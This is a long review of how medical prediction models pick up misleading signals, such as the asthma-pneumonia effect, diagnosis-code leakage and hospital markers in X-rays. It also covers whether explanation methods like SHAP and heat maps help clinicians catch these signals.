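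The new figures also show that TREWS was usually not the first sign of trouble, since about 70% of the patients across the two groups already had a lactate order when the alert went off. The alert could still have helped these patients if it prompted a doctor who was waiting for results to start antibiotics sooner, but that is different from detecting sepsis that nobody had suspected. Comparing quick and slow responses to an alert also can't show how either group would have fared without it.

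## Cases in which inspection exposed a misleading signal

One of the first large comparisons of medical prediction models also lacked data on how patients would have fared with different care. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify patients with pneumonia who could safely stay at home, where treatment is cheaper and more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight types of model, including logistic regression, a neural network and a program that learned if-then rules. The data covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Clinical experts chose 46 inputs from more than 250, and one of the 46 was whether the patient had asthma.

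The researchers judged each model by the death rate among patients it predicted would survive. When the models predicted survival for about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of that group died. The eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other, so this test gave little reason to prefer or distrust any model.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the project's rule-learning program. One of its rules classified any patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 as high-risk. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low-risk, so the developers penalised the program more for missing a death than for a false alarm. With a penalty 30 times as large, it labelled 1,521 of the test patients (35%) low-risk, and 15 of them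 died.

On one of the project's datasets, the program also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually admitted the patients with asthma directly to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average.

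*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) describes how the team reached this explanation. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but when they saw the rule, they thought the pattern was probably real. They also said that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and may seek help sooner. None of the 46 inputs recorded treatment, so the explanation relies on the doctors' knowledge of how hospitals worked. It is still more convincing than the alternative that the asthmatic patients were younger, because a later model that took age into account found the same effect.

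The rule was accurate for patients who received the usual care, but the project's models were meant to change that care. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with prompt intensive care and 20% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die in hospital. A model trained on hospital records correctly gives asthmatic patients a 5% risk. A doctor who used the model to send home the lowest-risk patients would start with the asthmatic patients, and their death rate would rise from 5% to 20%. To make this decision safely, the doctor needs P(death | asthma, do(home)), the risk of death if an asthmatic patient is sent home, rather than the model's estimate of P(death | asthma).

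Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, which is false for the asthmatic patients. They could not test this assumption because their database had no outpatients and a trial that sent severely ill people home at random would have been unethical. Testing the models on new patients from the same database could not reveal the error, because the asthmatic patients in the test set had received the same intensive treatment.

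Caruana points out that an insurer could use the same prediction safely. To set money aside for future care, the insurer needs to estimate how many patients will die under usual treatment, and knowing which patients have asthma makes that estimate more accurate.

A physician reading the list of inputs would have had no reason to object to asthma, which clinical experts had included. The direction of its effect suggested a problem, and finding that direction required an interpretable model.

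### How an additive model made the effect visible

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the team decided not to use them on patients. The rule learner had found the asthma pattern, so the team reasoned that the neural networks must have found it too, along with others that nobody knew about. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but a developer could correct this by changing a single weight.

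Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, which has this form:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted risk of death and β₀ sets the baseline. Each curve fⱼ gives the contribution of one input, such as age. In logistic regression these curves must be straight lines, but here they can take any shape that fits the data. The second sum covers pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The pneumonia model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs.

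Because the model only adds the terms together, a reader can graph each one and see how much it raises or lowers the risk. For example, with a baseline risk of 10%, the left side of the equation is about −2.2. Being under 50 contributes −0.27, which lowers the risk to about 8%. Being 86 contributes +0.35, which raises it to about 14%. The graph for asthma has only two points, and the one for patients with asthma is lower.

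This readable model was also slightly more accurate than the alternatives the researchers tested. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

The graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, like asthma, appeared to lower the risk of death. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed these two effects. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with these conditions had also received earlier and more aggressive care, but recommended checking this before changing the model.

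Another graph showed a low risk for patients whose blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, was recorded as zero. Caruana and colleagues took this as a sign that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy, which would be a case of informative presence. That may be true, but Cooper and colleagues note that the database recorded both missing and normal values as zero, so the low risk could instead reflect healthy kidneys. The same coding produced an odd graph for heart rate, in which 91% of patients had a value of zero and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

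### How the model could be edited

Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to repair the asthma term. A developer can set it to zero, or experts can redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so setting one to zero leaves the average prediction roughly unchanged.

Caruana argues that deleting the asthma column before training would not solve the problem. A likely reason is that wheezing and chronic lung disease are also inputs, and their terms could absorb some of the effect of asthma during training. Setting the asthma term to zero after training, by contrast, leaves the other terms unchanged.

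Neither repair is complete. Setting the asthma term to zero treats patients with asthma like otherwise similar patients, although doctors believed that those with asthma were in more danger without hospital care. Someone redrawing the graph must decide how far to raise it, and this database could not be used to work that out because it contained no patients treated at home.

The graphs also don't show causes. The risk curve for age, for example, rises slightly at 67, which might reflect retirement or a change of insurance, or might be an accident of the data. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing one input can change the graphs of others.

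Inspection becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. In the same paper, a model of hospital readmission had 3,956 inputs, too many to examine graph by graph, so the researchers looked at which inputs contributed most to individual patients' predicted risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top four were all counts of earlier hospital stays. A physician would quickly recognise these as a record of past care and would probably find them sensible predictors of another stay.

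### Diagnosis codes assigned after discharge

The pneumonia data had a second weakness, which would not show up in any graph. The database kept the most abnormal finding from each patient's first 48 hours in hospital, so a blood pressure reading could have been taken well after the decision to admit the patient. Ambrosino and colleagues describe the inputs as typically available to an emergency physician, which is true of the types of measurement but not necessarily of the recorded values.

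Hospital diagnosis codes are a more extreme case of this problem, because hospitals assign them after the patient leaves or dies. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues trained models on these codes alone and got AUROCs of about 0.97, higher than those of published models that had used many other inputs from the same database. In their logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the predicted odds of death by about 220, a code for brain death by 113 and a code for palliative care by 98.

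A less obvious code, for a superficial injury to the cornea, was the 17th most important input in one model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff are more likely to record such a minor injury when the patient is stable. If so, the code is mainly a care-process signal and carries little information about the eye.

Of the 92 studies that the researchers checked, 37 used same-admission codes, although the MIMIC documentation explicitly warns against using an admission's codes to predict its outcome. The search started with the papers that had the most citations per year. The count doesn't show how much the codes inflated each study's results. A code for long-standing diabetes describes something that doctors probably knew when the patient arrived, and a model with many other inputs might rely little on the codes.

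Some hospital data include a flag for conditions that were present on admission. Coders assign this flag after the diagnosis codes, so it is no more available at the bedside than the codes are and does not solve the problem. Ramadan and colleagues recommend that developers instead use the time when the record system stored each entry.

A physician reading the full list of codes would question "brain death". A summary that listed only "diagnoses" would be much less likely to raise suspicion, because physicians routinely use diagnoses. To notice the problem, the reader would have to know when hospitals assign the codes.

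### Hospital of origin in chest X-rays

A model that works from an X-ray has one input, the same image a radiologist would use, so any misleading signal is in the pixels.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They kept a third set, from Indiana, for testing. Reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

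A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from both places combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined figure was higher because the network could score better by recognising where an image came from. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital had an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined images. The network's AUROC on images from Indiana was 0.815, so the drop from 0.931 is not good evidence that it read X-rays less well in a new hospital.

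Another network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

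To test whether networks used this information, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
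| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on images from familiar hospitals when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, but its results in Indiana were best when the hospital did not predict the diagnosis at all. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction. The experiment is still strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and performance in the familiar hospitals changed with it.

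Training and testing in a single hospital does not remove the problem. Among portable X-rays at Mount Sinai, a network distinguished those taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers discovered this only when they looked through the images.

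### Hip fractures and the patients who have them

An image can also carry information about the patient and about how urgently a doctor ordered it. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues studied 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. They trained networks to predict fractures, along with five facts about the patient (such as age and whether the patient had recently fallen) and 14 about the hospital process.

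The networks predicted all 20 variables better than chance. Their AUROC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for the fracture itself. A model that used only facts about the hospital process, without the image, predicted fracture better, with an AUROC of 0.89.

The researchers then tested the fracture network on groups in which these facts could not help, by matching images with fractures to images without fractures from patients similar in age, sex and other respects. The network should still do well on this test if it recognises broken bone, but not if it recognises the sort of patient who breaks a hip.

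| How the researchers chose the patients without fractures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar on all patient facts | 0.67 |
| Similar on patient and hospital-process facts | 0.52 |

The 95% confidence interval for the last result ran from 0.46 to 0.58, so the network may have performed no better than chance. Most of its apparent performance came from information about the patient and the process of care.

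Badgeley and colleagues repeated this test on a hip-fracture network that Gale and colleagues had developed, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. The test was less strict because they had fewer facts on which to match the patients, but the remaining differences between patients could not easily explain such a high AUROC.

A radiologist would accept a hip X-ray as an input and would already know that a recent fall makes a fracture more likely. The danger is that the radiologist counts the fall twice, once from the patient's history and again through the model's score. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the network's prediction with the patient facts as though the two were independent, which gave an AUROC of 0.84. A model that learned from the image and the patient facts together reached 0.86. The average loss was small, but it is a poor guide to how badly double counting might mislead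 a doctor about one patient.

### COVID-19 X-rays from different collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their positive and negative X-rays from separate collections. Any difference between the collections, however trivial, predicted the diagnosis perfectly in the training data. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, most published papers took their images of people without COVID-19 from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A model trained to distinguish those images from X-rays of adult patients could succeed by telling children from adults.

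In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) followed the usual design of taking positive and negative images from different sources. They trained networks on 408 positive images from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and other online images, and more than 100,000 negative images from the NIH. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

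The drop was similar in simpler models, so the size of the network did not cause it. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, which made it less likely that the networks had failed only because the Spanish patients had milder or invisible disease.

To find out what the networks were using, the researchers first made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. They then trained a second type of network to alter negative images until they resembled positive ones. This network made the lungs cloudier, as COVID-19 does, but it also added and removed markers.

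Neither method proves that a particular marker changed a prediction, so DeGrave and colleagues edited the images. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the positive image's marker and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image, where it tended to be in positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

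Testing at another hospital does not expose every such signal. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so either could serve as a shortcut in both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the networks' remaining performance on the second dataset came from shortcuts.

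More careful data collection can remove some of these signals. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that check a dataset for one suspected shortcut at a time. The networks showed that sharpness and contrast distinguished positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists. They detected neither signal in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though other shortcuts could remain.

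A physician reviewing the COVID-19 models would have learned more from a description of where the images came from than from the list of inputs. A reader without medical training can see the flaw in comparing sick adults with small children, but only if the developers report the children's ages.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is a leak of air into the space around the lung, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Many X-rays that show a pneumothorax therefore also show a drain, which is much easier to see than a thin rim of air.

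Zech and colleagues warn that a network trained on the NIH images could learn to detect the chest drain used to treat pneumothorax. Like a blood-culture order in a sepsis model, the drain shows that a doctor has already acted. In the emergency department, such a network could miss patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who most need the diagnosis.

Suppose a drain is visible in 80 of 100 images with a pneumothorax and in 20 of 1,000 images without one. A model that detects only drains would have an AUROC of 0.89. It might do equally well in another hospital, because doctors there use drains too. Among untreated patients, its AUROC would be 0.5. A developer can expose the problem by testing the model only on images without drains.

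A radiologist would be most likely to recognise this signal of all those in the images, because the tube is plainly visible and its purpose is obvious. But the radiologist would have to check how many of the positive training images came from patients already under treatment.

### Whether newer imaging models still use shortcuts

Newer networks can still learn shortcuts, including some that people cannot see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which diagnostic models exploited features such as chest drains, scanner types, text markers and surgical skin markings. It also notes that networks can recognise a patient's sex from a brain scan and race from several kinds of medical image, although clinicians generally can't say how.

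Saliency maps are of limited use for signals that physicians would not use, because a person looking at the highlighted area may see nothing unusual. Achara and colleagues therefore compare three networks: the suspect model, a model trained for the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex, and a network trained to predict sex. They divide each image into regions and rank the regions by their importance to each network. The suspect model may be using sex as a shortcut if its ranking resembles the sex-predicting network's more closely than the balanced model's ranking does.

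Researchers tested measures of shortcut use on chest X-rays with fluid around the lungs and on brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease. The measures changed with how strongly sex and diagnosis were associated in the training data. This is evidence that networks still learn a shortcut when the data contain one, but it doesn't show how many imaging products in hospitals rely on shortcuts.

Earlier work cited by Achara and colleagues found that a network can contain information about a patient's sex without using it for the diagnosis. Similar rankings of regions in two networks are only indirect evidence that the diagnosis uses this information, since the networks can rely on the same region for different reasons. The researchers therefore also reduced the influence of the regions they had identified, and accuracy improved for the patient group on which the model had performed worst.

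## Experiments on whether explanations and clinicians catch a misleading signal

Caruana's team found the asthma effect by reading graphs of their pneumonia model, which was possible because the model was a sum of separate terms. Most medical models can't be read this way, so developers run a second program that tries to explain the model's predictions. This program usually estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction if the data are tables of patient records, or draws a heat map of the areas that contributed most if they are images.

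### Sharing a prediction among its inputs

The best-known credit-sharing method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. If a model predicts a patient's risk of death from the number of tests ordered and the lactate level, SHAP divides credit for the prediction between those two inputs.

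| What is known about the patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 10% |
| Many tests | 18% |
| High lactate | 22% |
| Many tests and high lactate | 40% |

Learning about the tests first raises the prediction by 8 percentage points, from 10% to 18%. Learning about them after the lactate raises it by 18 points, from 22% to 40%. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

credit for tests = ½ (18 − 10) + ½ (40 − 22) = 13 points

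credit for lactate = ½ (22 − 10) + ½ (40 − 18) = 17 points

The credits add up to 30 points, the difference between this patient's prediction and the average one. With more inputs, the rule averages over every possible order. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so the software often has to approximate.

These credits describe the model and can't show why an input predicts the outcome. In Hospital A, where doctors ordered more tests for patients who looked ill, the model that used only the test count predicted a 9.9% risk of death for patients with many tests. The average was 2.9%, so the count gets 7 points of credit. But the same 1,000 rows of data could have come from a hospital where the tests themselves harmed patients, or from two pooled hospitals, one with sicker patients and a larger standard panel. Training would produce the same model in each case, and SHAP would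 give the count the same 7 points.

The credit given to the test count also depends on the comparison group. Hospital B gives every patient many tests, so the model predicts a 9.9% risk for all of them. An analyst who used Hospital B's own patients as the baseline would give the count no credit, even though it causes the model to overestimate their risk.

When two inputs overlap, an input can get credit even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose doctors on a ward order a blood gas for exactly the patients who breathe fast, and a model that uses only the breathing rate predicts a 47% risk for those patients, 37 points above the average. To estimate what the model would predict from the order alone, the software has to fill in the missing breathing rate. The order gets no credit if the software fills in the rates of random patients, but half of the 37 points if it fills in the rates of patients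 with the same order. Both methods are in use, and a physician usually can't tell from a bar chart of credits which one produced it.

### What a heat map shows

The simplest heat maps show how much the model's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses one of the network's last layers to highlight larger areas that contributed to the prediction. Both maps show a location, and the viewer has to guess which feature there affected the output. A bright patch over a rib could mean a fracture, thin bone or a marker on the film.

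Some heat maps may show little about the model. *RoentMod* (2025), which describes a program that alters chest X-rays, cites studies in which heat maps stayed nearly identical after researchers replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers. Such a map may just trace the edges in the picture. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes from experiments with watermarks and image lightness that explanations follow what stands out in an image more than what is informative.

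### Shortcuts planted on purpose

To test whether explanations expose a shortcut, researchers need a model whose shortcut they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained such models on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In one experiment, the model judged a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, and the researchers pasted a hospital tag onto every training image from before puberty. In other experiments, they added stripes or blurred the background.

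They then checked whether each model relied on the planted signal. They added the tag to images that the model had placed in another class, and counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of these switched to "pre-puberty". They counted a model as sound only if fewer than 10% switched for each of the planted signals.

Heat maps highlighted the tag when the researchers tested a faulty model on tagged images. For the hand X-rays, the maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. But the maps of sound models, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the same images, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily have rejected a good model.

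The shortcut is harder to catch when an engineer doesn't know about the tag and happens to look at images without one, because no map of such an image can highlight the tag. On untagged hand X-rays, three of the four heat-map methods did produce different maps for faulty and sound models, with similarity scores of only 0.35 to 0.39. That would help only someone who had a sound model for comparison and could tell that a shortcut caused the difference. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

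Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. Besides heat maps, they tested lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction, and concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a feature the user names.

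| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

*Median rating, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).*

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. The researchers concluded that the explanations were ineffective for anyone who did not already suspect the shortcut. That conclusion seems slightly too harsh on heat maps, since people who saw them rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, even without a warning. But their rating of 3 was still neutral, and a reviewer who feels neutral about a faulty model may well accept it.

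*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. Both positions can be true if the explanations contain traces of a shortcut but people fail to notice them.

### Replacing the eye with a statistical test

OSCAR, a method from Achara and colleagues, looks for such traces by calculation. It measures how a suspect model's ranking of image regions differs from a balanced model's, measures how a sex-predicting network's ranking differs from the balanced model's, and correlates the two differences.

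In the chest X-ray experiment, nearly all the women in the suspect model's training set had fluid around the lungs and nearly all the men did not, with only 25 exceptions of each sex among 10,000 images. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how the researchers divided the images. It fell towards zero as they added more exceptions to the training set.

Checking whether a network contained information about sex would not have exposed the shortcut, because a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex almost as well from the balanced version's internal data (AUROC 0.909) as from one suspect network's (0.924).

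Using OSCAR to repair the X-ray models worked poorly. When the researchers reduced the influence of the regions it had identified, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 26% to 30% in one network and fell from 35% to 33% in another. The large improvements were in models that classified photographs of faces.

OSCAR can test for a shortcut that people cannot see, but someone must first suspect it and label the images for it. It would not have found the metal token in the Mount Sinai X-rays unless a researcher had thought to test whether the hospital mattered.

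### Altered images for physicians to judge

Another approach is to ask physicians to describe whatever they see. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five programs that distinguish melanoma from harmless skin lesions, including two smartphone apps. For each program, they trained networks to produce two altered versions of a photograph, one the program would call benign and one it would call malignant. Both versions had to look realistic and stay close to the original, so the differences between them were clues to what had influenced the program.

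Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these images without knowing which version was which. They picked the one that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. The programs also responded to the surrounding skin. Hair and skin grooves made some of them more likely to predict a benign lesion. For one program, the dermatologists noticed a difference in the pinkness of the background in 42% of the pairs of skin-microscope images.

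The researchers checked the last finding by shifting the colour of 20,260 images and running the programs again. A pinker tint moved one program's predictions toward benign and one app's toward malignant, as the earlier altered images had suggested. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore change the diagnosis. A heat map would probably have missed this effect, because a tint covers the whole picture.

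Some of the signals are hard to classify. Brown spots on the surrounding skin may reflect age or years of sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, but they don't appear in the established diagnostic guidelines. The altered images also didn't distinguish darker skin from poorer lighting. DeGrave and colleagues warn that the method can miss patterns people don't notice or have no words for, so it works best for signals that a dermatologist can see but wouldn't think to use.

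### Clinicians shown a biased model

A correct explanation is useful only if the clinician acts on it. The main test of this is a 2023 randomised trial in *JAMA*, led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

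Each clinician assessed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three, from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One such biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

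| Model's advice | Change in accuracy, prediction alone | Change in accuracy, with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

*Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0%, with 95% confidence intervals.*

The harm from biased advice was far larger than the benefit from standard advice. Heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped modestly, made no difference or made things worse. The trial makes it very unlikely that they recovered the full loss.

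If clinicians always responded as they did in this experiment, advice without heat maps would do more harm than good once about one in five predictions was biased. With heat maps, the threshold would be about one in three. Both thresholds are rough because the confidence intervals are wide and clinicians might become warier of a model that was often wrong.

Malcom and Smith report that the heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But to detect the bias from a heat map, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area lay outside the lungs, realise that low bone density is a sign of age, and conclude that the model was using age in place of evidence of infection. The clinician had to do this while also working out why the patient couldn't breathe.

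Nearly 67% of participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. The researchers suggested that training might help, or that text might work better than images. Later studies give only limited support to either idea. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Qazi and colleagues in which lessons about AI did not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

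### Later trials with doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge to the Michigan result in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in revised form in August 2026. They showed 153 primary care physicians photographs of skin diseases with a model's diagnosis and its confidence in that diagnosis. Some physicians saw only this information, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a large language model.

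The model's advice raised the physicians' accuracy by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice did not significantly lower it, whatever the explanation. In a separate experiment, 623 members of the public had to tell melanomas from moles. Advice with a written explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the model was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Advice without an explanation raised it by 8.6 points when right and lowered it by 14.6 points when wrong.

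Xu and colleagues attribute the physicians' resilience to their expertise, and their finding that 320 medical students relied on the model more in the same task supports this. But the physicians named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time without help. If their unaided accuracy was similar on the cases that the model got wrong, following all of its bad advice would have lowered their accuracy on those cases by at most 11.5 points. Clinicians in the Michigan trial started at 73%, so their accuracy could fall much further. Another difference is that the dermatology model made ordinary errors, whereas the Michigan researchers built a consistent bias into theirs.

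It may also matter whether physicians see the model's answer before or after giving their own. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the model was right. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 points higher when the model's answer came first. The researchers therefore recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's. But a doctor who couldn't solve the hard cases would also count as deferential, and by the end of the experiment physicians were about equally accurate in either order.

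Citations to the medical literature can persuade doctors in the same way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), advice from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 doctors from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors who had been wrong accepted a correct answer 77% of the time when it had a supporting citation, compared with 34% without one. Doctors who had been right resisted a wrong answer 35% of the time when it had a citation, compared with 92% without one. The questions with citations were different from those without, so part of the gap could reflect the questions themselves. Still, the doctors seem to have treated a citation as a reason to trust the answer, whether or not it was right.

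Other studies suggest that heat maps add little even when nobody has planted an error. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The improvement from adding heat maps to the predictions was not statistically significant.

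Explanations closer to a specialist's reasoning may help clinicians more. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, reported a benefit for dermatologists. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment in which radiologists improved more with explanations of features in the image than with comparisons to typical cases. It also cites a study in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts did not gain significantly. These studies mainly concern general diagnostic accuracy, and clinicians who do better with a good model's explanations won't necessarily spot a bad model.

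### Who can use an explanation

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods are unlikely to make models trustworthy, transparent or fair when a doctor is deciding about one patient. It recommends thorough testing of models instead, both in the hospital that built them and elsewhere. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Boris Babic and colleagues argued in *Science* the same year that an explanation produced afterwards gives doctors only "ersatz understanding", because the opaque model still makes the decision.

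The trials mostly support the critics on bedside use. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) likewise summarises the research as showing that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to a model's advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanations against these criticisms. The best evidence for this defence comes from model development, where inspection has exposed faults that ordinary testing missed, including the asthma effect and the markers on COVID-19 X-rays. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives another example, a model that Deasy and colleagues trained to predict deaths in intensive care from a large database without first choosing which inputs to include. Closer inspection showed that a visit from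 a priest was one of the strong predictors of imminent death.

Even a test in another hospital might have missed the problem with the priest signal if families there also called a priest when a patient was dying. Thorough testing therefore can't fully replace inspection, although Ghassemi and colleagues hoped it might.

A developer can also investigate a suspicious explanation much more easily than a doctor can. A developer auditing the biased pneumonia model could compare its predictions for thousands of patients just under and just over 80, change the age in a record and rerun the model, or ask a radiologist why the ribs were highlighted. Each clinician in the Michigan trial saw only three biased predictions, each for a different patient.

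## Studies that found signals physicians had missed

Investigating a surprising prediction sometimes shows that the model was right about something physicians had overlooked. High accuracy can't establish this, because a model that only reproduces doctors' suspicions can also be accurate. Researchers have therefore needed evidence that depends less on doctors' judgment, such as deaths among untested patients or patients' own reports of pain.

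### Testing for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, examined 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015 to see whether doctors were testing the right patients for a blocked coronary artery. The definitive test is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and looks for a blockage on an X-ray. The cardiologist can open the artery with a stent, a small metal tube, during the same procedure. Doctors may first order a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works harder. Both tests are expensive, and catheterisation can cause kidney failure or a stroke.

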